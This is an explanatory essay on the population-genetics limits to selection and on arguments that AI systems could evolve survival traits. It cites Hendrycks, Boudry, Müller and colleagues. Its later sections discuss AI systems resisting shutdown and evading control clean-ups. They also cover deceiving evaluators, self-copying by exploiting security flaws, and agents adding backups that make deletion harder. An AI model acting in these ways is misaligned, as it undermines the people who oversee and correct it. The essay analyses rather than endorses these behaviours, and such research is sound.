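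Selection acts on copying accuracy indirectly, because a *mutator*, a gene variant that causes extra copying errors, lowers fitness only through the mutations it produces. In an asexual population those mutations stay with it, so a mutator that adds 0.01 harmful mutations per generation eventually has a disadvantage of about 1%. In a sexual species, recombination soon separates the mutator from the mutations it causes. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* reports an estimate by Lynch that the mutator's disadvantage is then roughly the harm done by one generation's extra mutations. If each mutation lowers fitness by 1%, that disadvantage is 0.01 × 0.01, or one part in 10,000. Selection can barely act on so small a difference when the effective population size is 10,000.

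Drift therefore limits how low selection can push mutation rates, and this limit is lower in larger populations. In *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) compared 14 species of bacteria and more complex organisms. As expected, they found that the larger the effective population size, the lower the rate at which copying adds or drops stretches of DNA. In 2012, Sung and Lynch's group had reported a similar pattern for single-base changes.

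Experiments also suggest that organisms could copy their DNA more accurately than they do. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, researchers deleted a DNA repair system from asexual populations. The populations could not regain it, yet some quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* notes that effective population sizes vary much less among vertebrates, so drift is a weaker explanation for the differences in their mutation rates.

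Mutators can still spread for a while in asexual populations, because they stay linked to any useful mutation they cause. If 1% of the cells in a flask make 100 times the normal number of errors, they produce about half of all new useful mutations. When one of these spreads, the mutator spreads with it. Six of Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations evolved much higher mutation rates. At the normal *E. coli* rate given earlier, a hundredfold mutator would gain about 0.08 mutations per generation. If a tenth of them are harmful, they eventually lower fitness by 0.8%, which a single 5% improvement outweighs. But this loss continues after the large improvements have run out, and selection then favours accuracy again.

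*High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* tested how far raising the mutation rate speeds up adaptation, using strains with rates up to 100 times normal. Over 3,000 generations, modest increases sped up adaptation. Some populations with the highest rates adapted less well, and their mutation rates fell sharply during the experiment.

### Bits of selection

Information theory can measure how much a round of selection accomplishes. Keeping one of n equally likely variants yields log₂ n bits, so each bit halves the possibilities. Choosing one of 16 variants yields 4 bits, whether a breeder is choosing among dogs or a company among trained AI models. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive. That is one child in eight, which yields at most 3 bits. Bits from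 successive rounds add up, so keeping the better half 20 times yields 20 bits, about as much as picking one variant out of a million.

A bit of selection usually yields less than a bit of useful design, because candidates are chosen partly by luck. If half the variation in a test score is noise, the top scorer of 16 candidates is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than the typical candidate, compared with 1.77 if the test were perfect. Picking the best of 1,024 variants provides 10 bits of selection, but it produces no new ability if none of the variants has one.

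A species can gain information without any new mutation. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) describes a species that gains one bit by going from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed. Conversely, a complex organ can reappear with little gain in information. If moles had lost their eyes because one gene switched off eye development, and the other genes were still intact, their descendants could regain a whole eye within a few generations.

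### How fast can information accumulate?

J. B. S. Haldane approached the question in 1957 by counting deaths. While a variant with advantage s spreads, selection removes a fraction of about s(1 − p) of the population each generation, where p is the variant's frequency. Meanwhile p rises by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the deaths per unit of progress, 1/p, and s cancels. Adding these up from a starting frequency p₀ gives a total cost of

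ln(1/p₀)

times the population size. Weak selection kills fewer individuals per generation but takes proportionally longer. For a variant that starts at one in a million, the total is about 14 times the population. Haldane took 30 as a typical figure for species with two copies of each gene. If selection could remove a tenth of the population per generation, one gene replacement would take 300 generations.

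In 1961, Motoo Kimura equated this cost with the information gained by fixing the variant, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains. Fixing a variant that starts at a frequency of one in a million gains about 20 bits. If a population doubles every generation and selection then removes half, it can gain at most 1 bit per generation, so fixing the variant takes at least 20 generations. Worden argued in 1995 that sexual species have a similar limit of log₂(n/2) bits per generation, where n is the average number of offspring per couple.

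The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer for sexual populations in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. It gains up to about one good position per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √G with recombination.

The square root comes from the spread of fitness among offspring. Random genomes have G/2 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the worse half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, and recombination then restores most of the spread. If G is 100 million, the first generation gains about 4,000 good positions.

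MacKay's gain in the first generation is only about half a bit in the information-theoretic sense, because a random genome often has 4,000 more good positions than average. But these increases in good positions accumulate, and with ideal mixing all 100 million positions are good after about 20,000 generations. That is an average of 5,000 bits per generation, well above Kimura's limit.

Worden objects that fitness doesn't add up this way. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so a good version of one cannot make up for a broken version of another. This objection is strong against applying MacKay's figure to an entire genome, but weaker for traits such as human height, which many genes affect slightly and almost independently. Recombination's advantage also depends on how selection works. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) reports that when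 selection acts on a noisy measure of fitness, asexual populations always evolve faster than sexual ones, which make no progress if the noise is large enough.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They define information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what mutation and drift alone would produce. For a population of size N, the gain per generation is at most

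kNC bits.

Here k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and C, the cost of selection, measures how unequally individuals reproduce. If the better half of the population reproduces equally and the rest not at all, C is 1 bit. The limit for an asexual population of 1,000 is then 1,000 bits per generation, a thousand times Kimura's.

A population comes close to this ceiling only when selection on each gene is weak. Suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a useful mutation and nobody else may reproduce. The mutation fixes at once, for a gain of 10 bits at a selection cost of 10. All 1,024 offspring result from the same choice, so 1,023 of the births add no information. Weaker selection on many genes is more efficient and can yield up to N bits per unit of cost. Hledík and colleagues conclude that earlier ceilings were so low because they came from models without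 chance, in which weak selection doesn't have this advantage.

They calculate that a human-like population with an effective size of 10,000 could in theory gain 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of what the genome can hold, at a selection cost of only 0.03 bits per generation. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

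### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, tried to use the speed limit to work out the maximum amount of meaningful DNA a mammal can have. He assumed that mammals get about one bit of selection per generation. He also used an old principle of population genetics, that each harmful mutation eventually causes one death, however mild its effect, because a milder mutation spreads to more carriers before it kills one. He reasoned that with an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per base, selection could protect about 100 million bases, which is 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

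His own simulation failed to confirm this, as he noted in an addendum. Another programmer, Wei Dai, found that the amount of information a sexual population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, not the inverse. According to a later summary on LessWrong, the original argument overlooked that one death can remove many mutations at once. If genomes carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, the number typically varies by about 100 between individuals. Removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 80, enough to offset that many new harmful mutations per genome each generation.

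Watkins had derived the same inverse-square law mathematically. He also derived a much lower limit for asexual populations, on the order of (ln N)/u, so Yudkowsky's reasoning is closer to the truth for organisms that don't recombine. For a mammal's error rate, the sexual limit would be about 10¹⁵ bits, but reaching it would require a population of more than 25 million with genomes far longer than any mammal's. The sexual limit also assumes that selection ranks individuals perfectly by their number of harmful mutations.

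The computer scientist Scott Aaronson separately objected in the comments that a program may contain far more working code than the bits anyone deliberately chose, because the chosen bits interact with random ones. Yudkowsky replied that every working base still needs protection from copying errors, however it arose. The evidence now also counts against his figure. Hledík and colleagues cite an estimate that selection constrains 8.2% of the human genome, or about 250 million bases, although these probably hold less than two bits each.

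### Has evolution had enough time?

A limit on the information selection can gain is a poor guide to how long a population takes to find a particular useful sequence. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) models the search as guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K, where each correct letter stays in place. The model works like the earlier combination lock, except that each round includes a new guess at every unsolved letter. The number of rounds needed grows as K log L, compared with K^L if each round started afresh.

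In their example, 20,000 genes each need a better version. They estimate 250 new mutations per gene per year and suppose that one in 10,000 is useful, so each gene has a one in 40 chance per year. All 20,000 succeed after about 400 years, compared with about 10^32,000 years if they all had to succeed in the same year. But the model counts a useful mutation as a success as soon as it appears. If each has a 1% advantage, only about one in 50 survives drift, which raises the wait to about 21,000 years, not including the time the mutations take to spread. More importantly, the model assumes that every gene can improve independently of the others.

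In the main model of *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014), sequences within a certain distance of a target work, and selection cannot distinguish among the rest. A random DNA sequence differs from the target at about three-quarters of its positions, and drift tends to keep it near that distance. If a working sequence must be closer than that, the search time grows exponentially with sequence length. Even if only half the positions must match, a random sequence of 1,000 bases has less than one chance in 10⁶² of working. Recombination and many parallel searches do not remove the exponential growth.

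One proposed solution is for the search to start repeatedly from near the target, for instance because a cell keeps duplicating a gene that is a few changes away from a new function. If a 1,000-base copy needs three exact changes, the chance that its first three mutations are the right ones is about one in 4.5 billion. Most copies mutate away from the target, but a large microbial population could produce enough copies for one to succeed.

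In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asked which kinds of biological control circuit can evolve from any starting point without an exponentially large population or number of generations. Suppose a cell should make a protein only when proteins A and D are both present, and every combination of proteins is equally common. A circuit that checks only for A is right 75% of the time, and adding a check for D makes it right every time. Selection can accumulate such improvements, and Valiant proved that circuits of this type can evolve.

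He also showed that another type cannot. Suppose the cell should respond only when an odd number of proteins from a certain set are present. A circuit that tracks all but one of them is right exactly half the time, no better than chance. Selection therefore cannot favor any circuit until one tracks exactly the right set, and the number of possible sets doubles with each additional protein.

*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) proves that on some landscapes, including some fairly smooth ones, even a steadily improving population can take an infeasibly long time to reach the nearest peak.

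In a harsh review, *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) points out that a modeller can obtain any search time, from logarithmic to exponential, by choosing the landscape. He considers Chatterjee and colleagues' solution close to a tautology, because it amounts to starting where success is likely. That is a little unfair, because they show that starting nearby is not enough unless the population can do it repeatedly. But he is right that only evidence about real landscapes can settle how long the search takes. As an example, he cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the split from chimpanzees. In his view, the main open problem is still how close together working sequences usually lie.

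## The argument that selection will give AI systems survival traits

The debate over evolving AI has mostly been about which traits selection would favour, and much less about how often those traits would arise or how many generations they would take to spread. Most later writers respond to an argument made by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. His argument depends on claims about which traits selection would favour and about how quickly they would arise and spread.

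### Five premises

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| AI systems differ from one another | Supply of variation |
| Later systems resemble earlier ones | Whether selection can act at all |
| Some systems spread more than others | Whether selection can act at all |
| Selfish traits help a system spread | Direction of selection |
| Competition is intense enough, and evolution fast enough, for those traits to become common | Supply and time |

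Hendrycks expects many AI systems instead of one, because companies, armies and individuals will want them for different jobs. He also expects new systems to resemble earlier ones, because developers can copy a system exactly, modify it, or train a new one with a similar architecture and data. Systems that sell well attract imitators.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that the conditions for selection can hold, but only between whole trained models, which developers copy, modify, release or abandon. It treats gradient descent within one training run as more like an organism's development, so it would not count training steps as generations.

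The fourth premise is that selection tends to favour selfish AI systems. By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. For example, a company is more likely to keep an AI whose removal would disrupt its daily work than one it can easily switch off. Hendrycks lists self-preservation and power-seeking as possible convergent traits, but an appendix adds that selfishness doesn't always produce them. An agent might spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring, or by sacrificing itself for similar agents.

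On the fifth premise, Hendrycks argues that selection is certain once the basic conditions hold, and only its intensity is open. Its intensity depends on how fast AIs adapt, how many different ones there are and how hard they compete. The main argument about speed is that adaptation depends on the number of generations rather than years, and several AI generations could fit into a few minutes.

Fast generations would make survival traits spread much sooner. If 100 systems compete, and a survival trait arises in one new copy in a million and gives a 10% advantage, the average wait for a mutant whose trait goes on to spread is 50,000 generations. That is five weeks at one generation a minute, but 25,000 years at one every six months. But selection also needs time to act within each generation. Being hard to switch off gives a system no advantage until someone tries to switch it off, and buyers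 cannot compare products that last a minute.

Hendrycks also doesn't estimate how often a new system would have a survival trait. AI systems vary in many ways, but they may not vary in this one. If the trait never arises, selection can't spread it, however many generations there are.

### People as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeders have often favoured obedience and killed or refused to breed aggressive animals, which has produced the opposite of selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks shows that natural selection, in a broad sense that includes breeding, will occur, then draws a conclusion that follows only if selection is blind.

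Under one definition, a population is domesticated when people control its reproduction. AI meets that definition because developers decide which systems to build, release and discard. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for killing, but people would have chosen those dangerous traits.

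Hendrycks anticipated the objection that developers choose which AI systems to keep. He argues that a developer who must keep up with rivals picks whatever is most competitive, so competition determines the choice more than the developer does. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under competition, because customers, regulators and liability laws punished accidents. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, but point out that breeders shaped animals and plants for centuries without knowing about genes.

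I think that comparison is too comforting.

Breeders can select against a trait only if they notice it. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. For a Darwinian explanation, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to stories about scheming AI, but Hendrycks also has a simpler case without scheming, in which evaluators reward answers that merely look right and so select for looking right. Human control therefore redirects selection most reliably when people can detect the trait.

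Boudry and Friederich also point out that Hendrycks does not make clear whether AI "mutations" would be copying errors or deliberate changes, or whether they would be small or large. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so copying errors alone would supply few mutations. They note that most computer viruses spread at different rates but do not mutate, which makes them marginal cases of natural selection.

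The claim that selection weakens when developers share improvements across lineages is less convincing. Bacteria also share genes between lineages, which can help a useful gene spread faster.

### Would it take thousands of generations?

In his 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that a drive for self-preservation doesn't come automatically with intelligence, since chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. In his view, someone must program the drive, or it must "arise from thousands of generations of blind selection".

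Population genetics gives no such fixed number. In the table, each required change arises in one copy in a million and the finished trait gives a 10% advantage, except in the first row, where the trait is already present.

| Starting point | Population size | Generations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% already have the trait and leave twice as many copies | Any large number | 7 to reach half the population |
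| One change needed | 1 million | 240 |
| One change needed | 1,000 | 5,100 |
| Two changes needed, the first neutral | 1 million | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| Two changes needed, the first neutral | 1,000 | 1 million |

The number of generations needed varies as widely in real populations. Nevirapine resistance took over one patient's HIV population in about 11 generations, while the ability to use citrate took 31,500 generations to appear in only one of Lenski's E. coli flasks.

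Selection does take thousands of generations in some cases. *Pan-Evo* gives the example of rare recessive variants in humans, which have an effect only in people who inherit two copies. If a variant's frequency is one in 1,000, only one person in a million has two copies, so selection has little effect on it. With a 10% advantage, the variant would need about 10,000 generations to reach a frequency of one half, compared with about 80 if a single copy were enough. AI systems don't inherit traits in this way.

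Boudry's two options also leave out learning. His own essay explains apparent deception in language models as imitation of the human writing they learned from. If so, deceptive behaviour is already common enough for selection to act on, and the first row of the table applies. The behaviour would still have to pass to later models and cause people to copy them more. Self-preservation could also come from instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of the essay, calls the assumptions behind this idea contested, but if the idea is correct, self-preservation needs no evolutionary history.

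Boudry's figure makes more sense for a complicated drive that small random changes must build from nothing, but thousands of generations could be far too few to produce one.

### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more urgent warning in PNAS. The abstract, reprinted in part in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments.

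The researchers address mutation supply, at least in general terms. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, evolvable AI could pass on traits it acquired during use, and could improve itself by design instead of waiting for random mutations. Their main recommendation, according to the release, is complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

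Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. In passages that Boudry quotes, they argue that farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect the farmer's control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might affect theirs. Control is also dispersed, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and a platform may favour engaging or evasive systems even if the original developer favoured docile ones.

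Boudry replies that breeding by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, so dispersed control may make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. This argument is persuasive where users choose deliberately, but weaker where a system spreads because nobody notices it or bothers to remove it.

They also warn that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will select for the ability to evade control, just as antibiotics select for resistance. Boudry agrees that this would happen if AI systems began to reproduce without supervision. Suppose each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of those that can evade it, and the survivors then multiply. If one copy in a million could evade the clean-up at the start, most copies could after four rounds.

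An imperfect clean-up favours copies that can evade it, but it can still make evasion much less likely. The clean-up doesn't create the first evasive copy, and if one copy in a million can evade it, a population of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing one. Removing copies also leaves fewer that could produce new ways to evade it. Similarly, HIV treatment does not clear the virus from the body, yet better drug combinations made resistance far rarer.

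Boudry repeated his doubts about the urgency of the threat in a PNAS commentary. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They begin with the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that policy should address the worst possible outcomes because these include the collapse of human society.

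This argument is about how to act under uncertainty and gives no evidence that the danger is near. It also goes beyond the quoted principle, which covers cost-effective measures but doesn't settle which restrictions are cost-effective.

Müller and colleagues also argue in their reply that evaluators can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that deception could give AI influence over people and therefore more chances to replicate. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They say that this is not yet a result of evolution but could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario.

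None of this includes an estimate of mutation supply. Self-copying could increase the number of individuals and generations, but selection has no effect among identical copies. Müller and colleagues had warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI, and Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 had a long history of evolution in animals. They accept this point and add that AI may be only at the first steps. They explain that their comparison was about a danger that people knew of beforehand and could have reduced by regulation.

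### Models and measurements

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution. He wanted the model to assume that people will copy the AIs that please them, at least at first, and that people can give AIs incentives through the kinds of contract employers use. He would not hire a ruthless assistant himself and doubted that everyone else would, and he asked how much ruthlessness people would want in AIs that work for them.

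*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) presents a model that makes something like the first assumption but not the second. Each AI designs its successors, with a certain probability for each possible design, and people decide how much computing power each design receives. That allocation is the design's fitness. Fitness need not rise, because the changes can be large and are not random. An AI could design a worse successor, which could then design an even worse one.

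Fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which keeps reproducing itself unchanged. Whether people benefit depends on what they reward. If both real usefulness and deceiving evaluators add to an AI's fitness, selection favours both. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment.

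In the model, if two lineages start at equal size and one grows 1% faster per generation, it makes up 99% of the population after about 460 generations. If it grows twice as fast as the other, it reaches 99% in seven.

The population in Harris's model is infinitely divisible, so a design with a one in a billion chance of arising is present immediately, as a billionth of the population, and can start to grow. A real population of 1,000 systems would almost certainly not contain it. The model therefore leaves out the wait for a rare variant, although Harris gives a clearer account of direction than Hendrycks does.

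In Harris's model, deception spreads because evaluators reward it, and the AI needs no drive to survive. This result also suggests that selfishness may be the wrong trait to worry about. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao take that position in the title of their paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), an experiment with competing language models, cites their paper.

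In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose measuring evolvability directly. An assessor would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist, what produces those changes, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry. Release rules would include bans on systems that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

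The five checks show whether evolution is possible, but not how fast it would be. The ancestry records could be more useful for estimating its speed, because they could show how many variants developers produce, how long a generation lasts, and how often a modified system is harder to remove than its parent. Those figures correspond to the population size, generation time and mutation rate in the formulas for waiting times.

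### Intelligent variation, blind selection

Biological rates of evolution may be a poor guide to how fast software evolves. Computers correct most random errors, new code comes mainly from deliberate programming or machine learning, and a useful change can reach machines around the world in seconds. Useful changes can also be much more common when an intelligent process proposes them than when they arise by random mutation.

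A designer could greatly shorten the wait for a useful trait. In a population of 1,000, a trait with a 10% advantage that arises in one copy in a million takes about 5,000 generations to establish itself. If one of every 100 proposed changes has the trait, the wait is less than a generation, and the main delay is the 90 or so generations the trait needs to spread. A designer can also cross a fitness valley by making several changes at once, without producing the harmful intermediates.

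Directed variation favours only traits that serve the designer's purpose. If the designer wants an AI that resists shutdown, that intention explains the trait better than natural selection does. If the designer wants something else, the trait would appear only by accident or as a side effect. Hendrycks's argument therefore cannot simply combine the speed of intelligent design with predictions drawn from blind evolution.

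Boudry and Friederich argue that even an AI that escaped human control and improved itself would probably plan its own evolution, so the process would still not be blind. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) calls the inheritance of acquired changes "Lamarckian self-modification" and distinguishes it from Darwinian evolution. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats agent-directed evolution as a third category.

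However, intelligent variation can occur with blind selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that Boudry discusses, uses a language model to rewrite coding agents, then tests the new versions on programming problems that people chose. Both the rewriting and the selection are purposeful. If similar agents rewrote and copied themselves where nobody tracked them, the rewriting could be just as intelligent while selection favoured whatever persisted.

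An agent might add automatic backups to recover from crashes. The backups would also make the agent harder to delete. If people then succeeded more often in deleting versions without backups, blind selection would spread a survival trait that the agent had designed for another purpose. The supply of such traits depends on how often changes made for ordinary purposes happen to help a system persist, and nobody in this debate has measured that rate.

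## AI training as a source of variation and selection

Most changes to an AI model happen in training, when a program adjusts the network's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In *pretraining*, the longest stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Developers then *fine-tune* it for particular tasks.

Nearly all AI training uses gradient descent, which is not blind selection. Each step moves all the weights of a single network down the calculated slope of the error, so no variants compete or leave more copies than others. Finding the slopes for seven billion weights takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take seven billion runs.

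Like evolution, gradient descent can stall at a fitness valley. If a mechanism has several parts and none of them lowers the error by itself, the slope doesn't guide training toward building it.

### Evolution strategies

Some training methods do rely on random variation. The original *evolution strategy* (ES), from the 1960s, made one altered copy of a solution and kept whichever of the two did better. Modern versions make N copies of a network, add random noise to every weight in each copy, and score the copies on a task. They then move the parent by

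(α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N),

where εᵢ is the random change in copy i, Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which its score beat the average, and α sets the size of the step. For a copy that scored below average, Z is negative, so the parent moves away from that copy's changes. The program then discards all the copies and starts again from the new parent.

Some evolution strategies train a model by making randomly altered copies of it and combining the results from every copy, including those that perform badly, into one update to the parent. The alterations are as blind as mutation, but the copies do not start competing lineages. There is therefore no clonal interference, in which beneficial mutations that arise in separate lineages compete with each other.

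In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights in this way, using only 30 copies per round. Earlier work had typically used thousands of copies for networks with a few million weights. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table compares ES with the better of two standard forms of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model on its own scored attempts.

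| Model | Accuracy before training | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The large lead of evolution strategies over reinforcement learning may depend on the setup. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found the two methods within three to four percentage points of each other and suggested that differences in implementation, settings or testing could explain the smaller gap.

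In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made large populations easier to run by giving each copy of the model a simplified random change that takes little memory. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights for 12 hours on 32 graphics processors. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 edition.

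They also trained a small language model from random weights, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. With a large enough population, the model's prediction error fell to 3.40 bits per byte of text, slightly below the 3.58 of a different kind of network trained by gradient descent. A population of 2 did far worse, and the largest population took about 180 times as much computing as gradient descent.

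### Why 30 copies can be enough

According to the waiting-time formulas, 30 copies per round should almost never include a rare useful variant, but the parent can improve without one. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that in a seven-billion-weight model learning Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 copies could score worse than their parent for much of a training run while the parent kept improving. A biological population whose offspring were all worse than their parents could only decline.

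A random change to seven billion weights points almost entirely in directions that don't help, and moving far in those directions does harm. But with so many weights, all the random changes have nearly the same length, so they do roughly the same amount of harm, which cancels out when the program compares scores. This leaves a small difference between copies that happened to move up the slope and copies that moved down it.

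Averaging preserves that difference and shrinks the useless movement. In Dailey and colleagues' simplest model, each step moves the parent a distance α up the slope and about

α√(d/N)

sideways, where d is the number of weights. With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times as large as the useful movement. Even so, at the settings they used, the whole step is only about one-eleventh as long as the random changes in the copies. Harm grows with the square of the distance in their model, so the step does about 120 times less harm than a typical copy suffers.

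The gain per step is then roughly a fixed benefit minus a penalty proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of copies. If three copies broke even, 30 would achieve 90% of the maximum gain and 300 would achieve 99%. In Dailey and colleagues' tests on Sudoku, the gain leveled off at around 30 copies.

Even a population of two copies can work. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces some failures of such small populations to converting scores into standard deviations from the mean. With two copies, any pair of unequal scores becomes +1 and −1, so a trivial difference moves the parent as far as a large one. Switching the conversion off prevented the collapse of one two-copy run.

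Sarkar and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, including sufficiently small random changes, the ES update approaches the slope as networks grow. ES then estimates a slope by trial and error, so its success with 30 copies is not evidence that 30 competing AI systems could evolve a new trait as quickly.

### How common are useful variants?

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tried something closer to a single generation of blind selection. They made up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a pretrained model, kept the 50 that scored best on a small set of examples, and had those copies vote on each answer. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this method mostly matched or beat standard training methods, including reinforcement learning and evolution strategies. The share of random changes that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size.

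The method depends on pretraining. Without it, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. The method also failed on a pretrained model with only 100 million weights. Gan and Isola conclude that a large pretrained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of variants, each good at some task and usually worse at others.

Many of the improvements were shallow. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a model with three billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points from presenting its answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

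The gains from random weight changes may not depend on a thicket, meaning a dense region of useful variants near the pretrained weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains, then left the weights unchanged and gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some words over others. This raised accuracy on 500 competition problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with altered weights. Varied answers, selection and voting can therefore account for most of the benefit. Useful variants may still be common near pretrained weights, but the success of random weight changes doesn't prove it.

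Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning needs to add little to what a model learned in pretraining. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that fine-tuning can work by adjusting far fewer numbers than the model has weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) separated the effect of fine-tuning into a part that was the same for every input and a part that varied. Across 18 models, the constant part alone produced about 85% of the improvement. This fell to 74% when the model had to learn an arbitrary rule, such as a made-up letter cipher, that pretraining could not have taught it.

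Pretraining by gradient descent has already done most of the search. Small populations start from a network in which many abilities need only slight adjustment, and in which large random changes in most directions do little damage. Starting from random weights can sometimes work too. Dailey and colleagues trained a network with 60,000 weights this way to recognise handwritten digits, using only 16 copies per round. Many small averaged steps can succeed where a single round of guessing fails, but for language models they require a very large amount of computation.

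### Rollouts as mutation supply

In reinforcement learning (RL), the variation is in behaviour. A model attempts the same task several times, choosing its words partly at random, and a program scores each attempt, or *rollout*. Gradient descent then makes the words in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. A successful behaviour spreads by becoming more probable within a single model.

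The mutation supply is the number of rollouts multiplied by the probability of the behaviour per rollout. A behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁶ appears about ten times in 10⁷ rollouts, and the chance that it never appears is less than one in 20,000. If a behaviour needs two independent steps that are equally rare, its probability is 10⁻¹², and the chance that it appears in 10⁷ rollouts is only one in 100,000. But if training rewards the first step alone until half of all rollouts include it, the complete behaviour should appear about five times in the next 10⁷ rollouts.

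Without a reward for the first step, nothing like stochastic tunneling can help, because rollouts have no descendants to inherit it. Each rollout starts afresh from the model, so an unrewarded first step usually becomes no more likely. It can still become more common by luck, because training reinforces everything in a successful rollout, including steps that contributed nothing.

When a rare behaviour does succeed, training can reinforce it strongly. GRPO, a widely used form of RL, compares each rollout with others on the same task and gives it an *advantage* of

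A = (r − r̄)/σᵣ,

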